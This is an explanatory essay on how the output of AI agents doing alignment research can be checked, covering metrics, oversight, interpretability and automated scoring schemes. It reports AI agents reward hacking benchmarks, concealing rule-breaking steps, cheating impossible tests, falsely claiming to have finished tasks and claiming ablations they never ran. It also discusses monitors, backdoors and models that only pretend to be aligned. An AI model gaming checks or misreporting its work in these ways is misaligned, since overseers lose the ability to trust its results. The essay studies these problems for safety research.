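# Using automated alignment research to check the work of AI alignment researchers

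## What has to be checked when AI systems do alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. They look for training methods that stop a model from flattering its users or helping with disguised harmful requests. They also measure how models behave, for example by writing tests for dishonesty, and trace what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer.

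Until recently, people did almost all alignment research. AI agents now do part of it with little direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on one research problem for five days (800 hours in total), choosing their own hypotheses and experiments. Anthropic calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. AARs produce results faster than people can review them, so someone or something else has to determine which results are correct and what they mean. Here, "verification" means all of this checking, which covers much more than formal proof.

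### A working day

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AARs on Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. Four "librarian" agents first survey the literature. Five AARs then start work in parallel. Each reads the survey, a briefing that names the benchmarks (standard tests that yield a score), and a leaderboard of what the other agents have tried. It searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the top-ranked one as a short paper, with a motivation, at least five references, the training objective and the data. The agent writes this paper before it has any results, and the system freezes the text so that the agent cannot later rewrite it to fit them.

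Next come two automated monitors. One, itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects the method if its training data come from a benchmark, from the AAR or from a larger model. The other compares the code with the paper and rejects any material mismatch. After approval the AAR trains the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and hands the result to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark the evaluator works out how much of the room for improvement the method has used up:

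$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves any benchmark score unchanged gets zero overall. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities. The score and the code go up on a shared forum, and the agent begins again in a fresh session with a memory file of what it has tried. This continues for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising. By the end there are roughly 150 scored methods for a single kind of misbehaviour, too many for anyone to rerun them all.

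### Why check an agent that has no wish to deceive

Much of the worry about AI researchers is about sabotage by a "scheming" agent, one that covertly pursues a hidden goal. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points to two ways evaluation can fail even without such an agent. One is reward hacking, where the AI gets a good evaluation by cheating. The other is what he calls cluelessness, where people look at the output and cannot tell what to think of it.

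Anthropic's nine agents, which were studying how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it, produced a clear case of reward hacking. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. The score was accurate but was no longer evidence about weak supervision, so a reader who saw only the score would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

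Agents also report their own work inaccurately. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that current AIs oversell what they have done and barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check. This is one experienced user's impression, but developers' own evaluations support it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from such evaluations, both on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also argue that training on human approval would leave mainly the errors that human reviewers miss.

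Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 AAR runs and discarded 2.4% of them (about 38) for cheating. In some, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score from noise in the scoring, as human researchers sometimes do. In others, it had concealed a step that broke the rules, which is harder to call innocent. Assuming that the agent is not trying to deceive is therefore a simplification even for today's systems, but it is useful because it shows how much checking would remain if the assumption held.

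### A result, a body of results, and a model

"Checking the research" can mean checking three quite different objects.

The smallest thing to check is a single result, such as a finding that a certain training method removes half of a model's sycophancy (its tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). A checker has to ask whether the code does what the paper describes, whether test data leaked into training, and whether the gain is due to luck. Luck is a concern when an agent reports the best of 150 noisy scores, as Chen and colleagues concede about their own comparison with human researchers. The checker also has to ask whether the score measures what the agent thinks it measures, and the mathematics shortcut above fails at this step.

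Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to check a piece of work. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, one can examine the book or ask who wrote it and how. With a human colleague, we usually have decent evidence about the author and the process, because we know she is mostly trying to get it right. This evidence is harder to get for an AI, so checking has to rely more on examining the output.

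The conclusion drawn from a whole body of research also has to be checked. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe. It can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. They imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming, and that all rest on the same theory of how such models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If the papers can only go wrong independently, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all mislead exactly when the shared theory is wrong, the chance is still one in five. Checking the papers one by one would not reveal the difference.

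The last thing to check is the trained model that the research produces. Chen and colleagues had AARs post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model came close to the alignment scores of the version that Anthropic released. They warn that they treated and measured only the ten failures they had chosen, so the finding does not directly apply to the model's overall alignment. They also ran the models from their main experiments through Petri, a tool that puts a model into simulated conversations meant to draw out bad behaviour. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls such evaluations only proxies for real-world misalignment and notes that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In the policy literature, *verification* often refers only to checking the trained model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety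 Research Priorities* (2026), for example, uses the word for assessing whether a system works as specified.

If one of these objects passes its check, the others may still fail theirs. A confused agent can, by luck, find a training method that works, and the method will improve the model even though the paper is wrong about why.

### What checks the checker?

In Chen and colleagues' set-up, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 does the research and another approves the code. If the model tends to miss a certain kind of data leak when writing code, it may well miss the same leak when reviewing code. Adding a third copy to check the reviewer would probably not help much. The same problem affects the scores, because a language model grades free-form answers on some of the benchmarks.

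The same regress appears on a larger scale in the plan Jan Leike set out in 2022, which is to build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts and let them carry the work forward. Bowkis and colleagues describe a version in which Agent 0 produces the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 produces the evidence for Agent 2, and so on. If nobody catches a mistake at one step, the next step builds on it.

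To end a regress like this, some check has to work without relying on judgement that shares the researcher's blind spots. More checkers of the same kind would not provide that. Chen and colleagues provide one such check by using the operating system to block the agents' access to the held-out data (test data that no AAR may see or optimise for), so the protection does not depend on an agent obeying a rule. Other examples are a program that checks a formal proof and a person who reruns an experiment.

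Researchers can also measure a checker's performance instead of trusting it. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of these errors that the second team finds is a countable measure of the checking procedure, but it only covers the kinds of error that a person or agent thought to plant.

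### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much we can rely on these anchors depends on the task. Leike distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks in 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues treat the distinction as a spectrum. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Writing the code that runs an honesty test on a model is crisp because the program either meets its specification or doesn't. Competent judges may disagree about a fuzzy task, which has no such criteria. An example is deciding what a good score on that honesty test implies about how the model will behave once people rely on it.

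People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can't state exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they are very good at recognizing one. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong and not merely divided. Their example from alignment is judging how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about whether the next real model will scheme. If experts err in the same direction on that question, asking more experts makes the error look better supported.

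A further term, *outcome-gradable*, comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on Anthropic's nine agents. A task is outcome-gradable if a fixed score can measure success without anyone's judgement. Their example is the problem of the weak teacher, known as weak-to-strong supervision. It stands in for the day when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and its measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

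$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model under the new method} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct answers, and a new method brings the strong model to 75% with the weak teacher alone, the PGR is 0.75.

Outcome-gradable research can still involve many fuzzy decisions, such as which idea to try or when to drop it. These decisions needn't be graded, because the final score shows whether they worked. But someone had to decide that PGR is a good stand-in for supervising a superhuman system, and no score can show whether that decision was right.

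### Looking inside a model

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, comes up throughout the debate on automated research. A network turns its input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers it learned in training, called weights. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called activations. Methods that use weights or activations are called "white-box", and methods that use only inputs and outputs are called "black-box".

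A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer, with one activation at a time. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, not to one each as early researchers had hoped, so researchers have moved to studying *features*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that is associated with a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A feature can involve many neurons, each of which can also be part of many other features.

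Researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder* to find features. This second network learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a very large dictionary of parts, but it may use only a few at a time. Each part is a candidate feature, which somebody then has to describe in words. Barez and colleagues caution that many of these candidates may be illusory or play no causal role.

A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. In a well-known case, two attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another, work together so that the model can pick up a pattern from its prompt. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input or output, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present in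 the network, but not that the network uses it.

To test whether a component causes a behaviour, a researcher has to intervene on the model. In *ablation*, she switches the component off, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and checks whether the behaviour changes. In *activation patching*, she runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. For example, one prompt might ask for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Italy. If copying one activation from the France run makes the model answer "Paris" to the question about Italy, then that activation carries the information about which country is meant.

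### Three claims about interpretability and verification

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as decomposing a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. It treats using interpretability to audit AI systems as a separate topic, and automating interpretability research as another. In arguments about automated research, the word "verification" tends to be used for all of these without distinction, and it covers at least three different claims. Later sections discuss each claim separately.

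One claim is that interpretability research is safe to delegate because progress in it can be graded. Suppose an agent describes a feature as "active on legal language". Anyone can then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activations on new text. If the score reflects whether the description is true, agents can work to raise it without an expert reading every explanation.

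A different claim is that interpretability tools can verify other AI systems. Here the trained model is what gets checked, whoever invented the tools. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most needed to find intentions that do not show in a model's outputs and to verify that a model lacks some capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

The remaining claim is that AI agents can review interpretability studies by rerunning the code, looking for missing controls, and judging whether the conclusions follow. This claim is about reviewers, so confirming it would not establish the other two. Even if an agent caught every mistake in a paper on lie-detecting probes, its review would not show whether such probes work on a model that has learned to lie well.

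## The case that the main gain is faster research

Some researchers want to automate alignment research mainly because there are more experiments worth running than people to run them. Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI and now head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has argued this since March 2022. On his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable systems.

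Leike doubted that people could find a complete solution to alignment by themselves. His plan has a smaller goal, which is to build a system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. The system needn't be smarter than they are, because it can work faster and run in many copies. A laboratory could then get alignment results by buying computing power, whereas today it has to find and train people.

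Later that year, Leike (2022) explained in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* why such a system should be easier to align than a general-purpose assistant. It wouldn't need persistent memory, internet access or permission to run arbitrary code. People would mistrust its output anyway and discard whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate. Researchers have since relaxed some of these restrictions. Chen and colleagues' AARs search the web, write their own training code and keep a memory file, so more now depends on checking their output.

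OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. It planned to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest.

### Why checking should cost less than producing

Faster output is useful only if people can tell good work from bad in less time than it would take to do it themselves. Leike assumes they can, because he thinks evaluation is easier than generation.

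Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to trust a thousand-line program. Reading the whole program closely enough to find a subtle error could take a day. If an AI assistant reports that a loop on a specific line may stop one item too early, the reviewer can check the report in a few minutes by looking at the line and running the program on a list of three items to see whether it skips the last one.

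The assistant's report is AI output too, but it is much easier to judge than the program. A person can therefore supervise the assistant, and the assistant can help the person supervise the programmer. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike presented this as the common theme of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In 2022 he favoured a version called recursive reward modeling, in which people evaluate a system's answers with help from AI, train the system on their judgements, and then use the improved system to help them evaluate harder answers. Leike does not expect this to work indefinitely, but it only has to work for long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

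Critics like the bug-finding assistant are better at rejecting bad work than at certifying good work. A confirmed bug proves that the program is faulty, but an assistant that reports no bugs may have missed one.

### Scarce people and cheap agents

In a 2026 Anthropic study, Wen and colleagues, including Leike, say that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can spend more time on the vaguer, riskier projects that most need human judgement. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours.

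Their nine agents cost about $22 per hour each, including the computing power to train models. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated alignment researcher at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers only the cost of running the language model, not the graphics processors, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Even at $22 an hour, a laboratory gets almost seven agent-hours for the price of one human hour.

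Anthropic also says, in its summary of the later study, that AI is beginning to build itself and that safety research has to keep pace. If agents speed up the work of making models more capable while people still do alignment research by hand, alignment research falls behind.

In *Alignment is not solved*, his latest solo statement of the view, Leike (2026) wrote in January 2026 that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the transcript reading. He also cites an informal poll from around November 2025, in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If managers would be indifferent between the staff and the tools at those figures, the tools made each person about 11–33% more productive. That is a real gain, but far smaller than compressing months of work into hours. The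 poll predates the autonomous agents of 2026.

### Volume in place of taste

Sceptics often reply that current models lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Anthropic suggests that sheer volume might make up for this by letting agents "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with very good taste would have reached directly.

The reasoning is simple probability. If each idea works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent ideas works is

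$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each idea has a 1% chance of working, a hundred ideas give a 63% chance of at least one success. A researcher with better taste, whose ideas work 5% of the time, gets about the same chance from twenty. So an agent with poor taste can match that researcher by trying five times as many ideas, if each attempt takes few resources.

This only works if the ideas really differ. When Wen and colleagues didn't give their agents separate starting points, the agents quickly converged on a few approaches and made much less progress. If a hundred attempts covered only five distinct ideas, the chance of success in the example above would be 5%, not 63%. Wen and colleagues addressed this by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, which added a little human judgment.

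Chen and colleagues got a different result when they tested human direction. They compared 30 runs that started from experienced safety researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the two groups performed similarly. But all the runs began with the same survey of published research, so even the agents without a human idea drew on years of human taste. Chen and colleagues say the comparison does not test whether human ideas help. The agents did converge. Of their methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one earlier paper.

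Chen and colleagues also tried forcing variety, by letting two agents test a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. In later simulated conversations, the winning method did much better than the usual one against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

Leike's answer is to let models try many things, including many that better taste would have ruled out, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. He adds that decisions that require taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. Even if agents never learned to make those decisions, automating the engineering would let the same people get much more done.

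Replication is good at catching lucky results. If a method scored highly because of a favourable random seed, ten reruns will show it. But replication won't reveal a badly chosen measure, because the method will get the same misleading score every time.

### More parts than people can inspect

Interpretability seems to fit this argument well. Suppose a sparse autoencoder yields a dictionary of a million candidate features, and a person needs ten minutes to look at the text that activates one of them, write a description and test it on a few new examples. Describing the whole dictionary would take about 167,000 hours, or more than eighty years of full-time work. At $150 an hour, that would cost $25 million for one model, and a new model would need a new dictionary.

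Circuits are also harder to describe than individual features, since a million features already form about 500 billion pairs. Researchers therefore choose which parts to study, usually starting from a behaviour they already find interesting. This is sensible, but it leaves almost all of the network unexamined, including anything nobody thought to look for.

Agents can also do much of the work in parallel. An agent that describes one feature doesn't have to wait for an agent that describes another, whereas in an ordinary research project each experiment tends to depend on the one before. The tests take little compute, because switching off a component and running the model again needs no new training.

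One method from the weak-teacher study is a small example of agents using such tools. Without using any labels, an agent trained probes on the strong model's layers to find a direction that separates true answers from false ones. It then gave more weight in training to examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agreed. The method scored very well, but the score measured the trained model's predictions, so nobody had to establish whether the probe had found a representation of truth. That may not matter if the goal is a better training method, but a claim about how the model works would depend on it.

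So there is a strong case that automation speeds up the production of interpretability results, because it gives people candidate descriptions for parts of a model that they would otherwise never have looked at. How many of those descriptions are true is a separate question, and for that the argument depends on the premise about evaluation.

### Testing the premise

Leike begins with evidence from outside alignment. For many mathematical problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, although nobody knows a quick way to find one. Football spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't have played in. Employers spend far less time judging their staff than the staff spend working.

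His example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference whose organisers sent some papers to two separate committees. He estimates that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviewers at three hours each). Yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and on 94% of decisions to accept the highest-rated papers.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of submissions at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. At the same acceptance rate, 77% agreement is better than chance, but each committee would still reject almost half of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since reviewers with the same training can share a mistake. Leike limits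 his claim, saying the premise seems true at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

Experiments with AI critics test the premise more directly. Leike reports that in OpenAI's 2022 work on self-critiquing models, people who had a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone. He found the size of the effect surprising because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He suggests that the human labellers may not have been very careful, or that models may just be good at noticing random flaws. The number of flaws found also doesn't measure false alarms, which take up reviewers' time and can lead them to reject sound work.

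The OpenAI researchers also tested whether models fail to report flaws they can detect. They compared a discriminator, which is trained to recognise flawed answers, with a critic, which has to state the flaw. The gap between what the discriminator caught and what the critic stated was surprisingly small, but Leike was worried that it did not shrink as models grew.

More recent evidence is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, though developers have put less effort into them than he had hoped. According to Leike's January post, Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing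 to improve.

This matters because Leike classes automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task. He thinks it can go ahead anyway, since researchers have made progress measurable in several areas, such as weak-to-strong supervision. Elsewhere they could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it becomes hard to exploit. That may well work, but it is a different argument, because it replaces a reviewer's judgement of each piece of work with a measure that people design in advance.

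### Would people recognise a good answer?

The premise that checking work is easier than doing it has known exceptions. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He claims that academic research, including alignment research, is not one of these exceptions.

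One objection is that people who can't solve a problem often can't recognise a solution either. Leike's own example is nutritional supplements. Buyers can't test what a pill contains or does, and the market is full of products that lack their advertised benefits. He also points out that an attacker can plant a backdoor (a hidden flaw that can be triggered later) in a machine learning model by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this could read the training code carefully and approve it.

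A commenter in the forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* raised the further problem that a system that searches for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer will also find proposals that fool the reviewer. The commenter cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Volume makes this worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. In his 2022 proposal, Leike wondered what the best of a million AI-generated alignment ideas would look like. Suppose one idea in a thousand is sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ideas and only 1% of the unsound ones. She accepts 900 sound ideas and 9,990 unsound ones, so about 92% of what she accepts is wrong. The 1% figure assumes that the unsound ideas are ordinary mistakes. If training has rewarded the system for her approval, she will accept more of them.

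Leike argues in one of his replies that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human research would have the same problem, because a person who found the solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can evaluate alignment work, but a weaker one to the commenter, because human researchers don't usually generate a million proposals and submit the ones that reviewers like best.

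He also says that reviewers can insist on evidence. If an AI writes code that depends on a certain large number being prime, but offers only its intuition that it is, an assistant can point out the missing evidence, and the reviewer throws the code away whether or not the intuition is correct. This wastes some good work, but an alignment project can tolerate more waste than a commercial product can. The rule helps where people know what adequate evidence looks like, but it helps less with questions such as whether the results of an experiment on a small test model apply to the next large one.

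In his January post, he adds that alignment researchers will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, since the work is in their own field. This seems right for any single piece of work, but it leaves open who would read thousands of them.

Together, the replies support the premise for work in which a rerun, a counterexample or a proof can expose an error, but much less for judgements about what a result means, where an assistant may have no suspected bug to point to.

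### The bottleneck moves to evaluation

Even where the premise holds, checking limits the gain. If agents produced results instantly and for nothing, people would still have to check each one before relying on it, so

$$\text{largest possible speed-up} = \frac{\text{time to produce} + \text{time to check}}{\text{time to check}}$$

By Leike's figures for NeurIPS, a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, which limits the speedup to about 84-fold. If a reviewer needs a working week to rerun the experiments and look for errors, the limit falls to 26-fold. If checking takes as long as the research did, the limit is twofold, no matter how many agents are running.

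The people who argue for speed accept this. Wen and colleagues write that the key bottleneck is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, and that researchers now have to find measures that agents can optimise reliably without overfitting. Anthropic says much the same in its summary, and calls for people to inspect the agents' results and methods. It also raises the possibility of an "alien science", in which models' ideas become too unfamiliar for people to judge whether they are sound.

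Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods at a scale people can't match, and people refine the best ones. People would still be responsible for the benchmarks, and Leike expects that job to get harder. He writes that today's models are not really superhuman, so researchers can still read what they produce. Once models are superhuman on many tasks, he expects researchers to be optimising against a test they can neither inspect nor fully trust.

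## The case that the main gain is work that can be verified

Some researchers ask which kinds of alignment research are easiest to test, and several of them choose interpretability. They hope that its tools can verify trained models, and that its claims are easy enough to check that people can hand the research to agents.

### Evidence that training has not shaped

OpenAI's plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) relied on the hope of learning more about the trained model. OpenAI would train an automated alignment researcher, using AI to help judge its work. It would then validate the model by automating the search for bad behaviour and using automated interpretability to search for "problematic internals". Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

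Leike explained on AXRP that validation needs its own methods because a model that wants to help and a model that only pretends to may give the same answers in training. If developers reward a model for passing a test, they may get a model that has only learned to pass it. They therefore keep some tests out of training to get an independent signal. Leike's example was looking inside a model and finding evidence that it is plotting against its developers.

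This independence is easy to lose. Suppose a probe flags dishonest answers and the developers retrain the model until the flags stop. The model may have become honest, or it may now represent dishonesty in a way the probe misses, and the developers can't use the probe to find out which. Throwing away every flagged model and training a new one is safer, but it still selects for models that pass the probe.

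Leike called interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He thought behavioural methods might be enough without it, and he had no good story of how even a complete solution to interpretability would align a superintelligence. But he thought it would be crazy not to try, because researchers can measure every activation in a network exactly and change any of them at will. He knew of no "slam dunk" interpretability result on language models at the time. A discovery about a reward model (the model that scores answers during training) would have impressed him, such as finding that it encourages behaviour its developers don't want.

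The need for validation also explains why OpenAI wanted to automate interpretability. A safety check has to show what individual units do and also cover the whole network, and people can't do both by hand. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in the older GPT-2, but Leike conceded that the explanations generally weren't very good. The plan relied on automated interpretability but left open how anyone would know whether the results were good.

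### A field in which agents can run the tests

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on joint work with Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments run on a computer, so an agent needs only a model and some computing power, and it can use existing software. Many of the claims are also causal. If an agent reports that a component produces a behaviour, anyone can switch the component off and see whether the behaviour stops. There is no such test today for a claim that a training method will keep a future model honest.

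According to Tan, general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code will already look for a circuit in a model if asked. He thinks the bottleneck moved in 2025 from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. He also thinks automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers automate some of the evaluation too. His group is building a reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, to do this, but he says they don't yet know how to evaluate the reviewer.

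Agents may not test a claim even when they could, and Tan's group found agents that claimed to have run ablations that their code did not contain. Even a real ablation can leave it unclear what a component does. Suppose an agent reports that an attention head handles negation, and the model fails on sentences with "not" once the head is off. The head matters, but the model would fail in the same way if the head handled short, common words in general. Trying sentences with "of" or "the" would distinguish the two explanations, but somebody has to think of that test. Tan gives a good reason to expect the tests to take little effort, but this doesn't show that agents will choose the right ones.

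### Scoring a method by what it helps to predict

Jacob Pfau's proposal removes the need to choose a test for each explanation. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau says on behalf of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute that existing scalable oversight methods are inadequate even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. In 2025 he argued that much interpretability work could avoid this problem because researchers can grade it automatically.

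He judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict facts about the model, not by whether it sounds right. The predictions must be more accurate, or take less computation, than those someone could make by studying only the model's inputs and outputs. He counts any white-box method that beats this black-box baseline as interpretability.

The argument is that successful interpretability methods would save time on some prediction tasks. Researchers can assemble a set of these tasks now, without first making progress in interpretability, and then let capable agents search for better methods, much as agents already search for better training code. Pfau assumes these agents roughly match a research scientist at a leading laboratory on well-defined, month-long projects.

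In the search, a research agent receives a target model $M$ and a set of training tasks, and develops an interpretability method $I$. The method runs once on the model's weights and activations, without access to the held-out tasks, and stores a representation of the model, $v_{I,M}$, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. A separate execution agent then attempts the held-out tasks twice, once without the stored representation and once with it. The system compares accuracy and computation across the two attempts, rewards the research agent for the improvement, and starts another round.

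Pfau writes the reward as

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[R_t\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim t}\left[I(x,t,v_{I,M})\right]\right)\right]$$

The innermost term is the answer the method produces from the stored representation for an input $x$ in task $t$. The inner average runs over the task's inputs, $R_t$ turns the result into a reward for that task, and the outer average runs over all tasks in the set $T$. In the procedure he sketches, $R_t$ depends on the gain in accuracy and the computation saved. The initial computation needed to build $v_{I,M}$ doesn't count, because one representation serves every task.

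The separation between the agents is important because an execution agent that learned from one round to the next might pick up information about the target model itself. It could then score well even if the representation wasn't useful. Pfau agreed in discussion that the execution agent should stay fixed, and suggested giving it limited access to the target model.

The held-out tasks screen out methods that work on only one task. A probe trained to detect one property is of little use on an unrelated task, though Pfau allows that a probe for the model's general confidence might earn some reward. A method that captures structure the network uses everywhere should help on many tasks. But the research agent learns from its score on the held-out tasks after every round, so after enough rounds they are no longer really held out. Pfau therefore wants a third set of tasks for the final test, and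 guesses that about 25 tasks would be enough for all three sets. An even split would leave only about eight for the final test, which is few for a claim about interpretability in general.

### Choosing the tasks

Pfau's tasks must take a lot of resources to predict from behaviour alone but few to validate, and interpretability must be able, at least in principle, to speed them up.

One of his examples is estimating the best score a model could get on a test with the ideal prompt. Without looking inside the model, an agent would have to try a great many prompts. Researchers can run a large search once to find the answer, then use that answer to grade every method they try. The search may take a lot of compute, but grading each method afterward takes little. Another task is predicting which of several training examples would improve a model most. The tasks don't have to be about alignment.

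Researchers also don't have to prove in advance that each task meets every condition. A task that is already easy to predict, or that interpretability can't help with, only slows the search down. If nobody can validate the answers to a task, the system can drop that task automatically.

An invented example shows how the scoring might work. Suppose the reward for each task is

$$\text{reward}=\text{accuracy gain}+0.5\times\text{share of compute saved}$$

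| | Without the method | With the method | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task one | 0.70 accuracy, 100 units of compute | 0.74 accuracy, 40 units | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.34 |
| Task two | 0.60 accuracy, 100 units of compute | 0.58 accuracy, 90 units | −0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.03 |

The mean reward is 0.185, and most of it comes from using less compute on task one. On task two, the method made the predictions worse and still received a positive reward. If compute savings had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the task two score would be −0.01. With the 0.5 weight, bad guesses can also receive a positive reward. A method that cut accuracy on task one from 0.70 to 0.30 but used only one unit of compute would score 0.095, more than the actual score on task two.

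Pfau concedes that the scheme might work only with a precisely tuned penalty for compute, and that finding the right penalty by experiment could take too many resources. So the score can be objective in that a program computes it, but a person still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given saving in compute.

### Why an AI judge cannot set the target

Pfau rules out tasks in which a language model grades the answer. An agent that optimises against such a judge will eventually learn what the judge rewards, and a method can then score highly without explaining anything about the target network.

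This excludes some of the most useful tasks. For example, safety researchers would like a method that finds situations in which a model behaves badly, including ones people haven't thought of. But at this scale, an AI judge would have to recognise the bad behaviour in each case. Pfau proposes developing the method on tasks with checkable answers, and only then using it with a judge to search for bad behaviour. He is unsure how much the method could be optimised in that last step before it began to exploit the judge's mistakes.

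The scheme also doesn't guarantee explanations that people can understand. One commenter on the proposal objected that an efficient representation of a model needn't be easy to interpret. Pfau agreed that the winning method might not look like interpretability as researchers know it. He requires that the method analyse the weights and that an agent with no prior knowledge of the network be able to use the result. A laboratory could then verify that the method predicts well without understanding what the method has found.

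### Scoring explanations by compression

A different approach is to score the explanation itself, on the idea that somebody who understands a network can explain its behavior in less space than somebody who doesn't. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross says that interpretability compresses explanations of large models, and that proofs can measure how much compression a researcher has achieved.

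Gross and his colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a simple algorithmic task and wrote several proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain value. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. The interesting proofs lie between these extremes. A researcher who finds structure in the network can prove a higher minimum accuracy with a proof of the same length, or the same minimum with a shorter proof.

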